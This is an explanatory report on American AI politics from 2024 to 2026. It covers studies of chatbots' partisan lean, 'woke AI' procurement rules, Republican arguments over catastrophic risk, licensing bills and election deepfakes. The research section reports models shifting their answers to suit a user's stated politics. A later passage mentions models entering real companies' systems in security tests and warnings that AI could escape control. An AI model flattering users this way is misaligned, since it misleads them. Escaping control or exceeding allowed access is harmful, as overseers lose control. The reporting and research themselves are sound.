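One weakness of questionnaires is that few people give chatbots multiple-choice questions. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall therefore asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the replies. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, so conservative resentment cannot explain the whole result.

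One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers gave both sides, and users trusted them more. Hall warned that perceptions are a limited measure, since how neutral an answer looks may not match how accurate it is.

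The ranking of companies depends heavily on the method. Americans in that study judged OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. They saw Google's models as close to neutral. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks xAI's Grok models as the most conservative on average, though still on the Democratic side, like every other model it tested. Its researchers asked models to answer 46 policy questions as American voters and compared the answers with a survey of 60,000 real voters.

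A single left-right score can also hide differences between subjects and tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download. Yet when the models classified news articles, they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, a mistake one would expect from a conservative reader.

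### What the companies found in their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measurements of political bias in late 2025, a few months after Trump had made neutrality a condition of selling to the government. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias.

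The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the share among political answers would be more informative.

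Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, such as requests for a persuasive essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model lost points if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. A Claude model did the grading, though GPT-5 agreed with it 92 percent of the time on a sample. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

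The Washington Post's 2026 analysis gave a different result. According to Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, but never only a right-leaning view. The companies' 2025 tests used older models, so the two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other. The tasks may also explain the difference, because a model can help both sides equally well when asked to and still lean one way when asked an open question.

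### Who is asking

The questionnaires have a more basic problem. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model's measured leaning changes with the topic, the wording of the prompt and the way news is framed. Many researchers have still used only one version of each question.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Models are often sycophantic, adapting their answers to what they can infer about the user. The researchers used the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties and changed only a short introduction, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

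| Who the model was told was asking | Share of questions on which its answers were closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

That one sentence shifted every model's answers from being closer to Democrats' on most questions to being closer to Republicans' on most. The introduction from a progressive had far less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified questioner much like a liberal one. In a follow-up, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the answer Democrats preferred 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic.

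The explanation is plausible, but the lopsided effect is not conclusive evidence for it. A model that starts closer to Democrats on 77 percent of questions can move at most 23 points further toward them but up to 77 points away. The researchers reply that the models with the strongest initial lean shifted furthest right, which they would not expect of models with fixed convictions. However, that correlation is based on only six models.

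The result weakens the Republican claim without refuting it. If a model stops giving progressive answers when users say they are conservative, it is hard to describe it as committed to progressive ideas. But people often do not state their politics before asking a question, and the models' default answers lean left. Those answers may also influence people. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment, published by Potter and colleagues in 2024, in which Trump supporters moved towards Biden after debating with a language model.

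### Slant, intention and government

Republicans often went from saying that AI was politically slanted to saying that somebody had intended the slant, and then that the government had caused it. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first, and it is weaker still for the third.

A model can lean politically without anyone intending it. Ceron and colleagues (2025) used software to classify political text in models' training data, and most of it leaned left (*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* also summarises their work). Fine-tuning can add to the lean because human raters reward the answers they prefer. Companies choose the data and the raters, so they are responsible for the outcome even if they did not seek it. A company may also aim for neutrality and fail to achieve it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss politics in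 a way that would not identify it as liberal or conservative, but its newer model's answers still leaned left in the Post's analysis. Americans also saw xAI's models as left-leaning, despite Musk's stated aims.

It is hard to blame the Biden order for ChatGPT's left lean, because Hartmann and colleagues published their result in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. Chinese models also lean left, and an American president has little power to influence them. On the Political Compass Test, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tied for the furthest left of the six that Törnberg and Schimmel tested.

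This doesn't rule out informal pressure on American companies. But in March 2025, three months after *Censorship's Next Frontier*, House Judiciary chairman Jim Jordan was still asking 16 technology companies for communications with Biden officials that might show such pressure. The request suggests that his committee had not yet found enough evidence to prove the charge.

### The civil rights reply

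Civil rights advocates reject the description of bias rules as ideology. They argue that if an employer's software turns away qualified women, correcting it enforces a law Congress passed in 1964, and that people don't have to be progressive to want that. An article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, discusses Trump's approach under the heading "An invitation to discriminate?" and contrasts his position with Biden's warning that careless use of AI had intensified existing inequalities.

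Some House Republicans accepted part of this. A bipartisan House task force on AI published its report the day before the Judiciary Committee's Republicans issued theirs. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the task force's recognition of "serious risks of discrimination and bias", particularly in police use of facial recognition.

The reply based on anti-discrimination law is persuasive when an AI system helps decide who gets a job, a home or a prison sentence. It is less persuasive about Gemini, because that law does not require a company to make its pictures of Vikings diverse. Democrats made the two kinds of case easier to confuse by speaking broadly of "discriminatory outputs", a phrase that could cover both a screening tool's rejection of applicants and a chatbot's remarks.

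The Trump administration later applied the charge of ideology to anti-discrimination rules as well. In the July 2025 order, Trump listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts he objected to in AI models. In 2026, the Justice Department extended the argument to employment law in an opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines. A civil rights lawyer would say these concepts help explain why a screening tool that looks neutral can be unfair.

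### From repeal to purchasing rules

Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day in office, accusing the Biden administration of having "trampled free speech rights", Michigan Public reported. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review Biden's AI policies. The order called for AI free from "ideological bias" (Adams, 2025, *Trump's AI Executive Order and What it Means*) but did not define the term.

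Trump had mainly removed rules until July 2025, when he added some. That month, the White House published an action plan that told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI risk management framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily, so they could still test for discrimination, but they could no longer count on federal guidance to support those tests.

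On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

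The word "intentionally" makes the second principle hard to enforce. The researchers' tests record a model's answers but don't explain them, so an agency that finds a left-leaning answer would still have to work out whether the developer put the judgement there or the model picked it up from its data. Companies can also comply by disclosing such judgements, because the principle exempts those that users can see. An agency could read the rule as applying equally to a model with a conservative slant, but Trump's only named example of a dogma comes from the left and doesn't encourage agencies to look for conservative bias.

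The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing guidance in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the draft would let the government run its own automated tests of a system's bias, truthfulness and ideological content. The government could suspend a system that failed and make the vendor pay to decommission one that violated the "unbiased AI principles".

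*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the principles among the main complaints of large firms including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Sun Media, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that a language model produces probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones. The alliance asked for a duty to make commercially reasonable efforts.

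*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration (GSA) issued the final clause at the start of October 2026 and made it mandatory from October 19. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. The government also kept the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content".

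Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the cuts. She explained that they reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The Pentagon then told its buyers in an October 20 memo that compliance was mandatory. According to Harper, officials received templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts. They may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The Pentagon also accepts that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does.

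### Government pressure in the name of neutrality

In 2024 Republicans warned that rules about bias would let officials influence what models say. Critics now make the same objection to the Republican rules. Hall, whose research supports the claim that models are slanted, wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not defined ideological bias, said how to measure it, or explained what would keep its policy from "sliding into government censorship".

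Trump's defenders can answer that the government is acting as a customer. An agency that buys a model to summarise documents has good reason to want accurate summaries, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, which it could not do to escape a rule that binds every developer. Trump accepted in his July order that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market. But the large companies sell much the same models to agencies and to the public, and changing a model for everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a separate government version. The pressure is also more direct than anything in the Biden order, since officials can examine a model's political content and a contract may depend on what they find.

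The final clause reduced this danger. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had criticised the draft, told Will that it offered "less opportunity for political weaponization", though it still left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the government should test models for bias but worried about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which an official might use to exclude a company whose model gave unwelcome answers.

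Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, had already written to AI companies in July 2025 to complain about one such answer, after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. In the letter, quoted by Brookings, he accused a chatbot of appearing to "disregard objective historical facts in favor of a particular narrative". A ranking of presidents is largely a matter of judgement, so the most neutral response from the chatbots might have been to decline or to set out competing views. But Bailey, who had the power to investigate the companies, treated the chatbot's opinion as a factual error.

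The charge of "woke AI" also spread to disputes that had little to do with chatbots' answers, such as one over what the military could do with AI models. After Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company, according to Sun Media. He told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security.

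## How Republicans spoke of catastrophic risk

Republicans largely agreed about "woke AI" in 2024, but they had no common view of catastrophic risk. Trump said AI frightened him. Vance and Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, suspected that much of the talk of danger came from companies that wanted to keep out competitors. Mitt Romney, a senator from Utah, wanted developers of the most powerful models to obtain a government licence, a stricter requirement than the reporting duty in the Biden order. All four wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they still disagreed about risk because that aim could support opposite policies.

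### Trump's fear of fakes

In a Fox Business interview on February 2, 2024, Trump turned from criticising the idea of a central bank digital currency to AI, which he called "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything" because there was "no real solution". According to The Washington Times (2024), his example was a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product. He said that even experts could not tell the difference and that this was a "tremendous problem in terms of security". He wanted fast action but did not say what it should be.

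Trump described a much worse danger in June on the YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast. In TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*, he imagines a fake video of the president announcing that 13 nuclear missiles will hit their targets in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. A rival leader who believed it might fire back at once. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk whether a country like Russia or China could tell that the video was fake, and that Musk had said there was no way. According to Spectrum News 13 (2024), Trump added that the other country would have to check "a certain code".

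The danger in Trump's story is that a fake video could deceive someone into launching nuclear weapons. False alarms have brought countries close to nuclear war before. TIME recalled that in 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five incoming missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose to ignore the warning. In Trump's story, one person makes the video and another decides to launch, so nobody loses control of an AI system. The obvious remedies are secure lines between governments and reliable ways to authenticate what a president says.

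Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that month that two California Democrats, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, were trying to require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Their rule would guard against an autonomous system starting a war, but it would not help in Trump's scenario, where a human is already making the decision and believes a deepfake. The Biden order came closer to Trump's concern because it included measures on deepfakes, but Trump had already promised to repeal it.

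In the same interview with Paul, Trump said "We have to take the lead over China" and complained that environmentalists' objections to AI's energy use could "hold us back". That summer he said on the All-In podcast that AI companies needed electricity "at levels that nobody's ever experienced before", which he had realised at a fundraising dinner with Silicon Valley "geniuses", Gizmodo reported. In August he told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that the country needed more natural gas and nuclear power to compete with China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

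Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, sees a change of heart in Trump between February and July, after he had won the support of several technology investors. By July one of them, Ben Horowitz, was describing a dinner at which Trump had called AI "very scary, but we absolutely have to win". The timing is consistent with Wright's account, and Trump told Paul that people he had met in San Francisco had helped him make sense of AI. But he still called AI frightening, even though he had added a reason to build it.

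He could easily fear this particular danger and still want to win the race to build AI, because a government can authenticate its president's statements without asking anyone to build weaker models or release them more slowly. Someone who feared losing control of AI would have had more trouble wanting to win that race.

### Vance, Cruz and regulatory capture

Vance voiced suspicion of calls for AI regulation at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on July 11, 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. According to the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he first acknowledged that more believable chatbots could help predators approach children online. He then worried that people were using this "legitimate concern" to justify rules that would entrench the big technology companies. He said their chief executives often came to Congress to talk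 about "terrible safety dangers" and ask for regulation as quickly as possible. If Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", he argued, it would help those companies rather than consumers.

Vance neither denied that AI was dangerous nor mentioned extinction. In *Vance offers AI contradictions*, Nover describes his position more strongly, as a claim that companies emphasised existential risk as a lobbying tactic. Vance's remarks delighted people who wanted AI companies to publish their models freely. VentureBeat reported that some of them shared a line attributed to him, "The solution is open source", but could not find it in the transcript.

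Vance had put his question to Morgan Reed of the App Association, which represents small software companies, and Reed agreed. Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, then accused the Biden administration and big technology companies of an "unholy alliance" to crowd out future competitors. Reed told him that if a federal agency licensed large language models, probably only companies worth trillions of dollars would be able to get a licence.

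Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, made the case most fully on July 31, when the committee met to vote on a group of AI bills. In his prepared remarks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*), he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs were hyping their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous. In his account, they then placed former employees in the government to write frameworks and bills, and applauded the resulting bureaucracy. Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

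Taken together, the two senators' remarks amount to this argument:

1. Large AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask the government for rules.
2. Rules burden small companies more than large ones, so the large companies would gain from them.
3. People with ties to the large companies help to write the rules.
4. The catastrophe is speculative. Existential dangers are "all theoretical", in Cruz's words, and nobody has seen AI do such damage.
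5. Broad rules would therefore protect the large companies from competition without making the public safer, and Congress should not pass them.

Vance relied on the first two premises and concluded only that Congress should be careful. Cruz needed the other two because he wanted to reject most of the bills in front of him. He accepted that AI carried some risks, such as cybersecurity weaknesses, and supported "incremental and targeted" laws against them.

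Cruz also grouped bias with catastrophe, as Harris had in London, but he did so to mock both concerns. He said the new bureaucracy would promise to stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, worsening climate change and even annihilating the human race. To an audience that already saw bias rules as left-wing ideology, this made a warning about extinction sound like part of the Democratic agenda.

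### What the argument explains

The first premise is true. Senior executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were also saying AI needed regulation.

The second premise is plausible, because much of the cost of following a rule does not depend on a company's size. If testing a model to a government standard cost $5 million, it would use 0.1% of the budget of a company with $5 billion to spend, but 10% of the budget of a start-up with $50 million.

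Vance puzzled commentators in 2024 because he wanted to rein in the big technology companies and praised Lina Khan, Biden's chief competition regulator, yet opposed new rules for AI. Wright explains this by a split in Silicon Valley. Established companies such as Microsoft and Google said they wanted regulation, while venture capitalists who backed start-ups thought these companies were trying to lock in their lead. A politician who sided with the start-ups could therefore want to break up Google and also oppose a licensing system that might protect its lead.

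But the venture capitalists had money at stake too, and neither senator examined their motives, though a company's interests are as much a reason to distrust its reassurances as its warnings. Large companies also did not all want the same thing. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told a Senate forum that AI was not an existential risk and did not need a licensing system, according to Roll Call. IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, and it promoted open models, which suited its business. It spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress about AI and other subjects in 2023.

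In its written statement for the hearing, the App Association opposed licensing, as Reed did, but rejected the senators' view that a handful of firms dominated AI. It described a market with "plenty of competitors" and argued against stopping the large cloud companies from expanding into language models.

### Where the argument fails

People can profit from a true warning. Smoke alarm makers gain from laws requiring alarms, and house fires are still a real danger. The first three premises could all be correct and AI could still be as dangerous as the executives said.

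Only the fourth premise is about the danger itself, and Cruz supported it by saying that nobody had seen such damage. That is good evidence against a harm that should already be common, but not against one that could happen only once or that only a more capable system could cause. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in a report quoted by Roll Call that if policymakers wait for concrete harm from the most advanced systems, they will almost certainly act too late.

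Many of the people who give these warnings also have no product to protect. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues, who wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), are mostly academics at universities in Canada, China, Israel and the United States. *Science* published the article in May 2024, two months before Cruz spoke. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, told Romney's group that there was a "significant chance" that advanced AI would pose an existential risk unless people handled it with extreme care (MIRI, 2024). Academics and non-profits have interests of their own, including funding and attention, but a licensing rule would not shield them from competitors.

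The premises about companies do not support the conclusion either, because legislators who fear regulatory capture can write better rules. At the July hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that companies should not get to "grade their own homework" and that public bodies should choose how to evaluate AI systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor, recommended stricter privacy rules for companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon than for small businesses.

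The computing threshold in the Biden order already worked as a tier of this kind, and a small company adapting someone else's model would have fallen far below it. The senators' worry makes more sense for a start-up that raises enough money to train a model above the threshold and then has to compete with Google under the same rules.

### How the argument has aged

Cruz's claim that the dangers were all theoretical has held up worst. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had got into real companies' systems during security tests. None of these incidents caused mass deaths, so extinction is still a prediction. But they showed that AI systems can behave dangerously outside the laboratory, which Cruz had more or less dismissed as science fiction when he said that the exaggeration would make Isaac Asimov laugh.

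The companies have also changed what they ask for. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that AI could escape human control. Within days, according to Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI were calling for slower development. Because these executives want their own companies to slow down, it is harder for a sceptic to say than it was in 2024 that they want friendly rules so they can carry on as before.

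Republicans who had made the capture argument in 2024 mostly kept to it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow down without forcing their competitors to do the same. Vance told reporters that the companies' "begging" for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

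Sacks's reply doesn't establish whether the companies are sincere. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, so an honest company would ask for a rule that binds everyone. A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would also ask for such a rule.

Some on the left share this suspicion. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in a left-wing magazine, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Wimbish and Dayen thought the government could use existing laws, as Schmitt had argued in 2024. Schmitt's example was mail fraud, which is illegal whether the fraudster writes the letter with AI or with a pen. That approach works for crimes with an individual culprit, but mail fraud law would not make a company test a model before releasing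 it.

### Romney's plan to license powerful models

Some Republicans thought catastrophic risk was real and wanted the government to act on it. Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed an AI licensing system with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in August 2023. On April 16, 2024, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas sent Senate leaders a plan with Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent. Reed's office called it the first framework in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

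The senators were worried about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), they cited a scientist from Argonne National Laboratory who had testified that a small group working in secret with powerful AI could develop a new weapon. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it and explained it to people without expertise.

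Their plan covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden order, if they were general-purpose or intended for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. It would have worked in stages:

- Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were, especially foreign ones, and report large purchases.
- A developer would notify the government before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.
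- Before release, the developer would have to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

Two Republicans were proposing a tougher rule on catastrophic risk than the Biden order, which required only reporting. Their party would promise in July to repeal that order.

They could do so partly because they had separated catastrophic risk from equity. The letter mentions bias once, in a list of other problems for legislation to consider, and the licensing evaluation would cover only safeguards against the four threats. Republicans who feared that a regulator would use safety tests to police a chatbot's politics had much less to fear from this plan than from an order whose definition of red-teaming included "discriminatory outputs". The senators also addressed Vance's main concern by promising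 not to bar new companies from the market.

The senators' plan left out the risk that developers could lose control of their AI systems. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the plan but asked the senators to cover this risk too, since such systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The omission probably made the plan easier to win support for, because senators already knew how to think about terrorists and hostile states.

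Romney told Roll Call in June that Congress was unlikely to pass the plan that year because "we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

### The December bill

On December 19, 2024, six weeks after Trump's victory, the group, now including the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill whose title emphasized competition over risk. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department oversee the most powerful models. The senators had added radiological threats to their list of risks, and they specified that the office could not require tests for any risk outside it.

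The office would design a test that each developer would run on its own model before release. The test would compare what people could do with the model to what they could do without it. For example, if 2 out of 100 untrained people could work out a dangerous laboratory step from books and websites, and 10 out of 100 could do it with the model's help, the model would have raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. If only 3 had succeeded with its help, the difference could easily be chance. The senators let the office decide what safeguards would be sufficient.

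The office could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough about the risks. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking the other rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

These are severe penalties, but the senators had softened the licensing requirement. The April plan barred developers from releasing a model until the government approved it, while the bill required the government to approve a model unless it found a reason to refuse. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes this as a "presumption of approval" that would prevent unnecessary roadblocks. Moran said the group had listened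 to the technology industry. A critic like Cruz might call that regulatory capture, though the change would help start-ups as much as Google.

Romney hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration, but the sitting Congress ended two weeks after the bill was introduced, and Romney left the Senate. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bill as defunct.

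### The "Manhattan Projects" draft

Some of Trump's allies had a different idea of what national security required. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported in July on a draft executive order with a section called "Make America First in AI". The drafters wanted several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, a prompt review of regulations they considered "unnecessary and burdensome", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

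The draft was not official policy. The Post's source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. A spokeswoman for the institute said the draft did not represent the institute's official position. The campaign replied with a link to an old statement that only Trump or an authorised member of his team could announce his policies. The draft is better evidence of what people around Trump were considering than of what he had decided.

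The drafters wanted public investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but they wanted companies to lead the checks on AI models. That makes the comparison odd, because the Manhattan Project was a secret government programme whose leaders controlled who could know what. Of all the proposals Republicans discussed in 2024, this one came closest to the arrangement Cruz had described, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules. Cruz did not mention the proposal in his July 31 speech.

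| Proposal | What developers of the most powerful models would do before release | Who would evaluate the models |
|---|---|---|
| Biden order, October 2023 | Report test results to the government | The developer, with no standard to meet |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Pass an evaluation and obtain a licence | A federal oversight body |
| Trump allies' draft order, July 2024 | Not specified in the Post's report | "Industry-led" agencies |
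| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Run a government-designed test and submit the results | The developer, then a federal office that could block release |

### Two conclusions from the race with China

Romney's group, Trump's allies and many other senators believed the United States had to keep its lead over China. Competition with foreign adversaries was a recurring theme at the July 31 meeting where Cruz spoke, according to DLA Piper. Romney's group and Trump's allies disagreed about how the country might lose that lead.

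One risk is that the American AI industry moves too slowly. If China can build equally good models, the time American companies spend on paperwork gives Chinese companies a chance to catch up. On this view, the government should remove rules and supply more electricity. Senator Ted Cruz warned that broad regulation would drive innovation "across the Pacific to China", and said the Chinese government was happy to let Congress handicap the American industry.

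The other possibility is that China or a terrorist group obtains a powerful model built by an American company. Romney's tests, security standards and customer checks rest on the reasoning that such a model is then more like a weapons design, so the government should want to know what it can do, who is using it and how well its developer protects it. A rule that delays a release by 90 days may be worth having if it keeps a dangerous model away from an adversary for years.

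Both claims could be true, but they conflict over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Wright notes that in March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said most Chinese models relied on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Cruz cited a New York Times report that China was using open-source AI to catch up. He gave it as a reason to hurry, but it also supports restricting what American companies give away.

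Although Vance's worry about China might have suggested restricting open models, he favoured them because he thought people could adapt them to escape the "woke" values he believed large companies were building into theirs. The investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen also argued about open models. Their dispute, as reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), centres on the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

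Supporters of open models reply that keeping a model secret slows China only if Chinese companies cannot build an equally good one. They add that secrecy also keeps the model from American start-ups and from outside experts who might find its flaws. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead American companies are, which changes from year to year.

Talk of China also helped the industry. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said he could have two very different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington. He said officials who wanted to punish technology companies became eager for American AI once he brought up China's plans. Cruz and Vance distrusted executives who used the fear of catastrophe to get rules they liked, but they did not apply the same test to investors who cited China to avoid regulation.

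Republicans have continued to draw both conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, speaking in March 2026 about keeping American technology from the country's rivals, asked technology companies to accept "some minor constraints" compared with their foreign competitors. That September, Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces."

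## Deepfakes and the dispute over political speech

Trump's story about a fake video starting a nuclear war was an extreme version of a fear politicians in both parties shared in 2024. Neither party defended tricking voters with deepfakes, and people had already made fakes of politicians on both sides. Congress still passed no rule for campaigns, because it would have to specify which false pictures of a politician are illegal. Many Republicans, who already accused the government of censoring conservatives, did not want officials to decide that.

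### Four cases from the campaign

The Republican National Committee released an early advertisement with AI-made images in April 2023, within hours of Biden's announcement that he would run again. *After being outmaneuvered by Trump on social media in 2016* (Subramanian, 2024) describes its pictures of a second Biden term, which showed China invading Taiwan, boarded-up shops, troops on the streets of American cities and migrants crossing the border. The advertisement carried a small label disclosing that AI had made the images. Few viewers can have thought that China had already invaded Taiwan, so the advertisement was closer to an ordinary attack ad than to a forgery.

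In January 2024, a robocall used a cloned version of Biden's voice to deceive New Hampshire voters, telling them that voting in the state's primary would bar them from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for a Democratic rival of Biden's, later admitted making it. Fortune (2024) reported that after the call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, confirmed that existing law banned AI voice cloning in robocalls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

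In March 2024, AI-generated pictures of Trump surrounded by smiling Black people circulated online, though nobody linked them to his campaign. *Fake images of Donald Trump with Black supporters highlight worries* (Brown and Klepper, 2024) reports that the pictures alarmed people on both the right and the left, and that some of Trump's allies thought the fakes undermined their real work with Black voters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, found that at least one picture had started as satire before Trump's supporters shared it as evidence.

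On August 11, 2024, Trump called a real picture fake, writing on his social network that Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had come, and news cameras had filmed them. A rule about labelling fakes could not have prevented this, because the false claim was a written statement about a genuine picture. That February, Stanford researchers cited by Brown and Klepper had warned that once people know images can be fake, they may start to doubt real ones.

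### Klobuchar's election bills

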